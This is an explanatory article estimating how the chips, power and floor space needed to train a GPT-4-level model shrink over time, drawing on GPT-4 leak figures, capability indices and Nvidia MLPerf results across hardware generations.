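# How the facility needed to train an AI model of a given capability shrinks over time

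## What sets the size of a training facility

Developers train large AI models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips that work together on one long calculation. The chips run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts the text well. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and several months. The size of the facility depends on how much calculation the model needs, how fast the chips do it and how long the developer is willing to wait.

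The largest AI facilities have grown very quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on about 500 systems. The leading system in January 2019, the US government's Summit, needed 13 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) of power. Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, needed about 300 MW by March 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, bases its ranking *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) largely on satellite images and permits. It puts the largest site of November 2026, in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment alone. The site serves the AI developer Anthropic. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

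Over the same years, the facility needed to repeat a given training run has shrunk. In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) estimated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete around 70 runs the size of GPT-4's in the 90 to 100 days that OpenAI needed to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, so each run would use about a seventieth of the site's capacity. Part of the reason is that newer hardware does more work per watt. Pilz and colleagues found that a system of fixed computing speed needed about 25% less power each year.

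### Chips, racks and throughput

A chip here means an AI accelerator, a processor that does very many multiplications and additions at once. Nvidia, the dominant supplier, released the A100 in 2020 and began shipping its successor, the H100, in late 2022. Manufacturers mount several chips, commonly eight, in a server alongside ordinary processors. Operators stack the servers in tall metal cabinets called racks and cable the racks together into a cluster. According to the Gradient Flow newsletter article *AI’s Design Constraints You Can’t Abstract Away*, racks in traditional air-cooled data centres draw 5 to 10 kilowatts (kW), whereas an AI rack now draws more than 100 kW.

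Computing work is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. It usually covers pretraining, in which the model learns from a large body of text, and leaves out post-training, the later tuning that shapes its behaviour. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse, especially because writers use the older abbreviation "FLOPS" for both.

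Every chip has a peak throughput, the highest FLOP/s that its maker advertises. The peak depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each value. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format FP16 and 19.5 trillion in the 32-bit format FP32. *GPT-4 Predictions*, an online essay from before the model's release, assumes the 16-bit figure for GPT-4's training. A peak figure therefore means little unless the format is given. The same problem affects the H100-equivalent, a common unit that expresses a site's capacity as the number of H100s that would match it. Pilz and colleagues define it by 16-bit speed in one part of their paper and by the fastest available format in others, and they advise readers to treat it only as a general sense of scale.

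In real training, a chip runs well below its peak speed. It spends part of its time waiting for values to arrive from its own memory or from other chips, and a hardware failure can halt the whole cluster until engineers restart the run from a saved copy. The speed the chip achieves is its delivered throughput, and dividing that by its peak throughput gives the utilisation. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), puts utilisation at 30–40% for most large training runs and reports no clear trend over time. Since utilisation cannot pass 100%, even perfect engineering would cut the number of chips needed for a run now at 40% by a factor of only about 2.5.

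Facility power is the electricity that the whole site draws, which is much more than the chips alone consume. An H100 is rated at 700 watts (W), but a common server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. EPRI estimates around 1,500 W per H100 in a large cluster, including extra overheads, which agrees with xAI's 150 MW for its first 100,000 H100s. Some of a site's power is lost in conversion or used for cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the ratio of total facility power to the power that reaches the computing equipment, so an ideal site would have a PUE of 1. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the average for AI data centres fell from 1.31 in 2016 to 1.10 in 2025, which leaves little to gain from reducing this overhead further.

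Published power figures do not always include the same equipment. Epoch AI's 1,037 MW for New Carlisle leaves out cooling. At the PUE of about 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for sites run by the biggest cloud companies, the whole facility would need over 1,200 MW. Peak draw sets the size of the site, because operators have to build for it. Pilz and colleagues found that the peak was about 1.5 times the average for supercomputers that reported both.

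### The sizing identity

One chip delivers its peak FLOP/s multiplied by its utilisation. Over a whole run it delivers that rate multiplied by the number of seconds. Dividing the model's training compute by this amount gives the number of chips:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training)

This is true by definition, and analysts use it routinely. For example, Pilz and colleagues compare the largest training runs with the largest machines by dividing each run's training compute by its duration in seconds and adjusting for an assumed utilisation of 40%.

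If the seconds cover the whole calendar time of the run, including the hours when the cluster stood idle after a failure, the utilisation figure already accounts for those hours. Subtracting them again is a common mistake that counts them twice.

The identity also shows that a developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. A chip-day is one chip running for one day, and the number of chip-days measures a run's size regardless of its schedule. Running 10,000 chips for 100 days and running 20,000 chips for 50 days both use 1 million chip-days, but the second option needs a site twice as large.

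Power follows from the chip count:

megawatts = chips × all-in watts per chip ÷ 1,000,000

All-in watts means a chip's rated power plus its share of the power used by everything else in the facility. Pilz and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the rated power by 2.03, to account for servers, switches and storage, and then by that year's PUE. For an H100 in 2024, this gives about 1,590 W, close to EPRI's 1,500 W. They use 2.03 for every type of chip, which they acknowledge is a weakness.

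Floor space follows from the number of racks:

floor space = racks × area per rack, including its share of aisles and cooling

This last calculation is the least precise of the three, because area per rack varies with the design of the building and chips per rack varies even more. Denser racks shrink the computer hall but do much less to shrink the cooling plant, which has to remove the same heat per megawatt whatever the rack density. Epoch AI explains that in modern sites, a liquid coolant absorbs heat at the racks and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. The cooling equipment tracks power closely enough that Epoch AI sometimes estimates a site's megawatts from the equipment visible in satellite images.

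### GPT-4's original training run

GPT-4 is the usual reference point for a large training run, but OpenAI has not published its training compute or hardware. The best-known outside account is *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis using information gathered "from many sources". OpenAI has not confirmed it. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that reposts leaked details, gives a training compute of about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on roughly 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

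| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Outside estimate by Epoch AI |
| Chips | about 25,000 A100s | Leak |
| Duration | 90–100 days | Leak; Lee uses the same range |
| Peak per chip | 312 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 | Nvidia's rating |
| Utilisation | 32–36% | Leak |
| Rated power per chip | 400 W | Nvidia's rating |
| Facility power | 22 MW | Outside estimate by EPRI |

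The midpoint of the reported duration is 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds. The run's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, divided among 25,000 chips, comes to 8.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per chip, or about 100 trillion FLOP per second over that time. The A100's peak is 312 trillion, so each chip delivered about a third of its peak. The run took roughly 2.4 million chip-days, so a single A100 would have needed about 6,500 years.

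The agreement between this result and the leaked 32–36% is weaker evidence than it looks. Compute, chip count, duration and utilisation have to satisfy the identity, so anyone who knew three of them could have calculated the fourth. Epoch AI's estimate is also so close to the leaked compute figure that the two probably should not count as separate evidence. The numbers are consistent with each other, and the utilisation is within the normal range for large runs, although according to the leak it was extremely low, partly because of the many failures that forced restarts.

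The method of Pilz and colleagues gives a power requirement of 25,000 chips × 400 W × 2.03 × 1.17 (their PUE for 2022), or about 24 MW. EPRI's figure for the cluster is 22 MW. The sources again overlap, because Epoch AI prepared EPRI's paper and three of the four people who wrote *Trends in AI Supercomputers* were affiliated with Epoch AI. GPT-4 probably needed a little over 20 MW, if the leaked chip count is right. EPRI dates the run to early 2023, whereas OpenAI has said that training finished in August 2022, but this barely affects the power estimate.

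The chip count matters more. A conflicting figure that circulated online was about 10,000 A100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would have needed about 195 days to do the same work, and the facility would have drawn around 10 MW. So even for the most closely studied training run of its time, and with training compute held fixed, the size of the site is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

Floor space depends on how much power each rack draws. The computing equipment accounts for about 20 of the 24 MW, which would fill about 2,000 traditional racks of 10 kW. Assuming a round planning figure of 3 square metres per rack, including its share of the aisles, the hall would cover about 6,000 square metres, a little less than a football pitch. Racks of 100 kW would reduce this to 200 racks and about 600 square metres. Cooling and electrical plant would need additional space in both cases.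 OpenAI could not have used the smaller hall, which is included only to illustrate the effect of density, because racks of the A100 generation were nowhere near as dense as 100 kW.

### Why the largest sites grow while each past requirement falls

The identity holds for growth rates as well as for single runs. In an example from EPRI, training compute for the leading models grows by a factor of 4 each year, run durations grow by a factor of 1.26, and hardware becomes 1.4 times as energy-efficient. Dividing 4 by both 1.26 and 1.4 shows that power demand grows by a factor of about 2.27 a year, close to the historical trend.

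If training compute stays fixed, as it does for someone repeating an old run, the first number becomes 1, and the power needed falls each year to about 57% of the previous year's level. If hardware improved but runs didn't get longer, it would fall to about 71%. Neither figure includes algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed for a given capability and would lower the power requirement further.

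The largest sites have grown because developers have scaled up training runs faster than efficiency has improved. EPRI warns that the factors are not independent. For example, a breakthrough in chip efficiency could lead developers to train larger models instead of building smaller sites. Its formula describes the past well but is not a forecast of how developers will react.

Sites at the frontier are also larger than any single run requires. Pilz and colleagues found that, between 2019 and 2025, the largest industry machines consistently had about 10 times the performance that the largest training runs needed, not counting the experiments that precede a final run. A data centre may serve many jobs and users at once. Conversely, a developer can spread one run over several sites, as Google DeepMind reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The identity gives a total number of chips,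 but whether they must be in one place depends on the networks connecting them.

The site needed to train a given model can shrink in four ways: faster chips, lower-precision arithmetic, longer runs, and better algorithms and data that reduce training compute. Faster chips reduce the power the site needs only if their speed rises by a larger factor than their power draw. Formats with very few bits can make a model worse, and a run that lasts too long ties up hardware and produces a model that competitors have already overtaken. The chips also need links fast enough to work on the model together and enough combined memory to hold it, so the site needs a minimum number of chips however fast each one becomes.

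## What it means to hold capability fixed

Faster chips and longer training times shrink the facility needed for a training run without changing the computation it performs. Better algorithms change the computation, so measuring their savings requires deciding what must stay the same. A "GPT-4 class" model may match GPT-4 in training compute, how well it predicts text, exam scores, or what it can do in practice, and the size of the facility needed depends heavily on which of these is meant.

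### Four meanings of "GPT-4 class"

The simplest way to hold capability fixed is to hold training compute fixed at about the amount OpenAI used for GPT-4, roughly 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under this definition, algorithmic progress cannot shrink the facility, because the number of FLOP stays the same. Compute is easy to count but a poor guide to ability. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to an Epoch AI article comparing the two models, yet *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-5 at 2.65 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09 on a combined scale of test results.

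Another option is to match prediction loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers like loss because it falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out that the "scaling laws" behind this pattern describe loss, not accuracy on any particular task.

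Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning longer before it answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b lets the user choose how long it reasons. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it scores 56.8% at the low setting and 71.5% at the high setting on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its parameters, and therefore its loss, are the same at both settings.

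Most claims about "GPT-4 class" models rest on benchmarks like GPQA, which are standard sets of test questions. If capability is measured this way, the facility can become very small. Training gpt-oss-20b took a little over 210,000 H100-hours, or about 100 H100s for three months. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, so at 30–40% utilisation the run used 2–3 × 10²³ FLOP, around an eightieth of GPT-4's total. OpenAI calls the model competitive with o3-mini, which Ho and colleagues rate far above GPT-4 (2.29 against 1.60). gpt-oss-20b therefore probably matches or beats GPT-4 on benchmarks.

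gpt-oss-20b does much worse on plain facts than on the exams. When OpenAI tested it without web access on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, it answered 91.4% of them wrongly. gpt-oss-120b, which is about six times the size, does modestly better on the exams but answers two and a half times as many SimpleQA questions correctly.

| | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 20.9 billion | 116.8 billion |
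| Training run, H100-hours | a little over 210,000 | 2.1 million |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 85.3% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 6.7% | 16.8% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 91.4% | 78.2% |

OpenAI expected this, since smaller models store less knowledge about the world. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) offers a reason why better algorithms may not close the gap. A model can work out the answer to a maths problem, but it has to store the year an obscure museum opened, and each parameter holds only a few bits. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions, from common to very obscure, and used them to compare 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a given number of parameters, newer models scored no higher than older ones on these questions, while scores on GPQA Diamond rose by about 2 percentage points a month.

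GPT-4 scores 68.6% on Li's questions, which on Li's fitted line corresponds to an open model with about 600 billion parameters, give or take a factor of three. On the same line, a model the size of gpt-oss-20b would score around 45%. Li's paper is a single-author preprint, and its method of choosing questions favours those that larger models get right and smaller ones get wrong. That selection probably exaggerates how closely the score follows size, though it doesn't obviously explain why the release date makes no difference. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) and *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also found that knowledge improves with size more reliably than reasoning does. *Capability Ceilings* reports nearly the opposite for the models and tasks it measured, so the question is not settled.

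If Li is right, a developer who wants GPT-4's knowledge needs a model with several hundred billion parameters in any year. This limits how far the memory requirement can fall more than it limits the FLOP requirement. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each token, and Li found that total parameters predict factual knowledge better than active ones. A developer could therefore store many facts without a matching increase in training FLOP, but the chips would still have to hold all the parameters. The developer could also give a small model a search tool, which would make stored facts less important.

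That leaves practical ability in a particular field, which most people care about most and which is the hardest to measure. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b and several other models with human experts on laboratory troubleshooting. Every model beat the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts on unpublished multiple-choice questions, but none did on a harder set that asked for written solutions to errors in protocols scientists had used. Users also complained about reliability. The online post *OpenAI's gpt-oss is already old news* includes the complaint that the model had few skills beyond those needed to match a stronger model on the usual tests. This is an anecdote, but it fits the SimpleQA results.

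Practical ability in one field can also take much less compute than general ability. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that training DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP. That is roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3, a general language model of the same period, needed.

### Why test scores become misleading

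A benchmark separates models only while their scores are in the middle of its range. Once several models score close to 100%, the test has saturated, and a small new model can appear to equal a much better one. Ho and colleagues say that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Errors in the questions can keep scores below 100%, so saturation isn't always obvious.

Contamination happens when test questions or their answers get into the training data. The risk grows with time, because people discuss published tests online and developers collect that text for their next models. OpenAI kept its multiple-choice troubleshooting questions unpublished for this reason. A developer can also train for the style of a well-known test without using its questions. Ho and colleagues write in their plain-language summary that models can do really well on specific benchmarks "without doing better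 across the board".

Each of these problems tends to make a fixed capability seem to need a smaller facility than it does. The test had more chances to end up in the later model's training data, and the later model's developer had more reason to optimize for it. An estimate that relies on one old benchmark will therefore overstate how fast the required facility shrinks.

### Placing models of different years on one scale

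The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to get around saturation by combining 41 benchmarks. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two tests with a difficulty of 145.4. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one.

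Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together from published and in-house results. If GPT-4 and a 2024 model were scored on one test, and the 2024 model and a 2026 model on another, the 2024 model links the two tests, so the fit can compare GPT-4 with the 2026 model even though they have no test in common. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, because doing so might build a trend in compute per unit of capability into the scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score is relative to those two.

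The original version by Ho and colleagues used a different unit but the same idea. It puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and the smaller GPT-4o mini at 1.66, so GPT-4o mini is "GPT-4 class" by this definition.

Capability scores carry considerable uncertainty. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o1-mini a score of 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that interval covers around four months of progress. Epoch AI also advises caution with estimates from before 2023, and in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* it describes coverage as "spottier" for smaller models, which are the ones a small facility would train.

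A more basic objection is that capability isn't one number. Anthropic's Claude models do better on coding tests than their overall scores predict, and worse on some tests with images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single number with four skills. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number is a simplification and say that their tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Equal ECI scores are therefore good evidence that two models are equally able at exams, but much weaker evidence that they have equal knowledge.

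### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown provide the standard account of what happens when a fixed capability gets cheaper. They reserve the word "performance" for direct measures such as loss, and use "capability" for the problems that a model can solve in the real world. Their model rests on these premises:

1. An investment of i dollars buys a compute budget b = f_h(i). Chips improve, so the same money buys more compute each year.
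2. A compute budget b produces performance p = f_a(b), given enough data. Algorithms improve, so the same compute produces better performance each year.
3. At any one time, more money buys better performance.
4. A model gains some "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain level.
5. Everyone keeps spending the same amount, benefits equally from improvements, and can use only the models that they train themselves.

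Combining the first two premises gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), a curve of performance against money that shifts upward every year. As it shifts, the same performance costs less (the access effect) and the same money buys better performance (the performance effect). Because both effects come from the same shift, the access effect can occur without the performance effect only if performance has hit a ceiling.

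The paper describes three actors: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual or small group. It gives no numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose Capability X costs $1 billion to reach at the start, and the cost falls tenfold in each period. The large investor spends $100 million, the company $10 million and the small group $1 million. At first none of them can reach X. The large investor reaches it after one period, the company after two and the small group after three. By then the large investor's $100 million buys as much as $100 billion would have bought at the start, so its models are well past X.

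Premises 3 to 5 imply that the largest investors reach new capabilities first. But Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that developers can miss a dangerous capability if they don't test for it, and that it may become apparent only after release. They expect most new capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, though AlphaFold shows that specialised models can be exceptions.

The paper then relaxes premise 5. Spending has not stayed constant. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, which widened the leaders' advantage. Leading developers also keep many of their algorithmic advances secret, so outsiders benefit from them later. And people often don't need to train a model, because they can pay to use one, download one or steal one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* suggests that open models that run on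 a personal computer trail the frontier by less than a year, though the gap may be wider on knowledge than on the benchmarks used to measure it.

Premise 4 now looks weaker than it did in 2023. The same model can have quite different abilities depending on how long it reasons, as gpt-oss-20b shows. The level of performance needed for Capability X therefore depends partly on how much compute the user is willing to use.

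The performance effect explains why developers have put efficiency gains into larger runs instead of smaller sites. A cheaper GPT-4 is of limited use to a developer whose competitors sell a better model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) similarly found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

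The main exception is tasks where performance is already close to its ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more barely improves accuracy, and small developers have caught up. It is unclear whether this will happen for more general abilities.

### What "training the model" leaves out

Training compute normally refers to the final training run, which produces the released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of developers' research compute spending that went to this run, including both pretraining and post-training. The rest went to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that the companies never released.

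| Developer | Research compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market. The cost of the final runs is an outside estimate that depends on assumed utilisation and rental prices. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's total.

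Experiments usually run at lower utilisation than final runs, so their share of the FLOP is smaller than their share of the spending. Spending may be the better guide for sizing a site, because a chip that sits idle between experiments still takes up space. If a developer's site is just large enough to finish its final run in 95 days, and final runs are a tenth of its computing, the whole programme would occupy the site for about 950 days. The developer could avoid this with a bigger site, or by renting chips elsewhere for the experiments.

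A developer copying an old capability might skip much of this work, since others have already found out what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. Copying can also hide compute through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. The compute that went into the stronger model doesn't appear in the smaller model's total, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models when they estimated algorithmic progress.

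Training figures also leave out the compute needed to run the model afterwards. This mattered less for comparisons before reasoning models, because models of similar ability took roughly similar amounts of compute to run. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b scores 42.1% at its low reasoning setting and 92.1% at its high setting, where it writes over 20,000 tokens per problem on average. It needs only 16 GB of memory, so a single user can run it on a good home computer, but serving thousands of people at the high setting would take many more chips. A developer who reduces training compute by relying on long reasoning has moved part of that compute to running the model.

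## How many fewer chips and megawatts each hardware generation needs

Repeating GPT-4's training run exactly would still take about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so only better hardware or a longer run could shrink the site. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000 A100s. Nvidia has since released three more generations of chips and claims that each of the last two needs a quarter as many chips as its predecessor for the same work, but standardized tests show gains of roughly two to three times. Power demand falls more slowly than the number of chips because each new chip draws more power.

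### The chips and their ratings

The A100 belongs to Nvidia's Ampere generation and the H100 to its Hopper generation. Nvidia sells the next two generations, Blackwell and Rubin, mainly in racks of 72 linked chips. The GB200 NVL72 rack holds Blackwell chips, the GB300 NVL72 holds an improved version called Blackwell Ultra, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 holds Rubin chips. Strictly, a GB200 is a board with two Blackwell chips and an ordinary processor, but the name often refers to a single chip, as it does in the table. Peak speeds are in PFLOP/s (thousand trillion FLOP per second).

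| Chip | On the market | Peak FP16 | Peak FP8 | Peak FP4 | All-in power per chip | Rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.31 | – | – | about 950 W | air-cooled, varies |
| H100 | late 2022 | 0.99 | 2 | – | 1,500–1,600 W | about 10 kW per server of eight |
| GB200 | by mid-2025 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | about 2,000 W | 120–140 kW |
| GB300 | late 2025 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | about 2,100 W | 120–140 kW |
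| Rubin | second half of 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 2,500 W | about 180 kW with site overhead |

The speeds are Nvidia's ratings, but most of the power figures are estimates. The A100 and H100 values use the methods of EPRI and of Pilz and colleagues. Nvidia claims that 2,000 GB200 chips need 4 MW, or 2,000 W each. The GB300 figure divides the power of a 140 kW rack among its 72 chips and adds 10% for cooling. Nvidia quotes 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100 MW site, or 2,500 W each.

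Nvidia often advertises higher speeds than these. *Nvidia Launches Next-Generation Blackwell GPUs Amid AI 'Arms Race'* (Wong, 2024) reported 20 PFLOP/s for Blackwell, twice the FP4 value in the table. This is a "sparse" rating, which assumes that the chip can skip multiplications by zero. Ordinary training rarely allows this, so the "dense" ratings in the table are the right ones for sizing a site.

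Nvidia also announces chips long before most developers can use them. It presented Blackwell in March 2024, but Constellation Research's *Nvidia releases MLPerf Training results as it ramps AI factories* describes the Blackwell-based GB200 racks as generally available from three large cloud providers only around June 2025. Claims made at a launch therefore apply to sites a year or more in the future.

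### Nvidia's claims

According to Wong, chief executive Jensen Huang said at the Blackwell launch that training a 1.8-trillion-parameter model in 90 days would take 8,000 Hopper chips and 15 MW, or 2,000 Blackwell chips and 4 MW. Analytics India Magazine identifies the model as GPT-4 and reports that Huang also gave an older baseline of 25,000 Ampere chips for three to five months.

Nvidia did not state the training compute. If it was 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the identity gives the speed that each chip would have to sustain:

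- Hopper: 2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (8,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 0.34 PFLOP/s
- Blackwell: 2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (2,000 chips × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 1.35 PFLOP/s

The Hopper figure is 34% of the H100's FP16 peak, close to the utilisation OpenAI reportedly got from its A100s. Huang's Hopper cluster therefore looks like GPT-4's original cluster with faster chips and no other improvement. It gains nothing from FP8, which doubles the H100's peak. The Blackwell figure is 54% of that chip's FP16 peak, which is implausibly high for a large run, so it must be based on lower precision.

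Nvidia's power figures also favour Blackwell a little. Its 15 MW for 8,000 Hopper chips is 1,875 W per chip, whereas the method of Pilz and colleagues gives about 1,590 W per chip, or 12.7 MW in total. With the lower total, Blackwell would cut power by a factor of 3.2 instead of 3.75.

Nvidia projects that training a 10-trillion-parameter MoE model on 100 trillion tokens in one month would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as GB200s, though it notes that this may change. The projection cannot be converted into FLOP/s per chip, because the compute needed depends on how many of the 10 trillion parameters are used for each token. Assuming 2,000 W for a GB200 and 2,500 W for a Rubin chip, using a quarter as many chips would reduce power by a factor of 3.2.

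### What the tests measured

Karl Freund of Cambrian AI Research told Wong in 2024 that only benchmarks would settle how much faster Blackwell was. The main ones are the MLPerf Training tests run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies submit the time their system takes to train a specified model to a specified quality, and other participants review the results. These results are better controlled than marketing claims, but they still show hardware at its best because companies choose which systems to enter and tune them heavily.

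The longest series of comparable results uses Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that uses every parameter for every token. Nvidia reports that training took 269 minutes on 512 Hopper chips and 121 minutes on 512 Blackwell chips in the June 2025 round, so Blackwell was 2.2 times as fast. In the next round, late that year, FP4 and better software raised the Blackwell GB200 to 3.2 times Hopper's speed, and the GB300 reached 4.2 times.

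The gains per watt are smaller than the gains per chip. If a GB200 draws 2,000 W and an H100 1,590 W, a 2.2-times speed-up means about 1.75 times as much work per watt. The 25% yearly fall in power that Pilz and colleagues found is equivalent to an efficiency gain of 1.34 times a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43), or about 1.8 times over the two years between the announcements of Hopper and Blackwell. Blackwell's first results were about in line with this trend, and the larger gains came later on the same hardware.

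In June 2026 MLCommons added a test based on DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters. Some systems finish the test in a few minutes because it covers only a small slice of training. It starts from a partly trained model because, according to MLCommons (2026), starting from the beginning would leave tokens spread unevenly among the model's experts for about half of the test, which doesn't happen for long in a real run. The times are useful for comparing systems, but they don't show how long it takes to train DeepSeek-V3.

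| Chips | GB200, minutes | GB300, minutes | Rubin, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49.4 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| 512 | 27.6 | 17.5 | – |
| 1,024 | – | 8.0 | 4.1 |
| 2,048 | 7.8 | 5.5 | – |
| 4,096 | 4.4 | 3.1 | – |
| 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.0 | – |

Most of these times are from the June 2026 round, as listed in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026). At equal chip counts, the GB300 was 1.4 to 1.65 times as fast as the GB200. The Rubin times and the 1,024-chip GB300 time are from November 2026. IT之家's Chinese news article *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* lists 8.03 minutes for 1,024 GB300s and 4.14 minutes for 1,024 Rubin chips, so Rubin was 1.9 times as fast.

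The best check on Nvidia's Rubin projection comes from CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. Its 256 Rubin chips finished the DeepSeek-V3 test 2.7 times as fast as its 256 GB200s, while Nvidia projected a factor of 4 for a much larger model. CoreWeave calculated the 2.7 itself, and MLCommons has not verified it. The gain per watt would be about 2.2. Rubin's software is new, and the GB200 improved by about 40% between its first two rounds of testing, so Rubin's measured gain may move closer to Nvidia's projection.

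Results from the largest systems understate what one chip can do. In June, 256 GB300s used about 8,600 chip-minutes to finish the same test that took 8,192 GB300s about 16,600, so each chip in the larger, record-setting cluster did roughly half as much useful work per minute. Much of that loss comes from running a short test in only two minutes. In a separate measurement of raw training speed, Nvidia found that chips kept 98.5% of their individual performance when it increased their number from 256 to 1,024.

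Nvidia was the only chipmaker with DeepSeek-V3 results in June. By November Google had entered its own chip, Ironwood, and reported a time of 1.70 minutes on 8,192 of them, a little faster than the June result for the same number of GB300s. The largest November system using chips from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in this type of chip, had 128 of them, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*. So far, only Nvidia and Google have demonstrated large gains in training speed at this scale.

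None of these results include electricity use, so every gain per watt given here relies on estimated power. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a more than tenfold gain in throughput per watt for Rubin, but for running AI agents, not for training models.

### The GB300's delivered throughput

MLPerf times do not convert easily into FLOP/s, but Nvidia reported in mid-2026 that the GB300 delivered 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per chip while pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips. This is the vendor's own measurement, not a projection. It is about a third of the GB300's FP8 peak, which is within the usual range of utilisation, but only 11% of its FP4 peak.

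The measurement is about 20% higher than the 1.35 PFLOP/s implied by Huang's example. At the measured speed, a 90-day run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1,600 chips and 3.4 MW. A real run would need more of both, since a short measurement leaves out hardware failures and other stoppages.

Huang's example was still optimistic for the chip he was presenting. The same page gives 606 trillion FLOP/s for earlier GB200 results on DeepSeek-V3. At that rate, the run would have needed about 4,500 GB200s, more than twice the number he gave. Developers could match his figure only two years later, with an improved chip and better software.

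### Why Nvidia's gains exceed the long-run trend

Pilz and colleagues define efficiency as a system's peak FP16 speed divided by its peak power. Their trend therefore leaves out gains from lower-precision formats and from anything that helps a chip run closer to its peak speed, both of which Nvidia's comparisons include.

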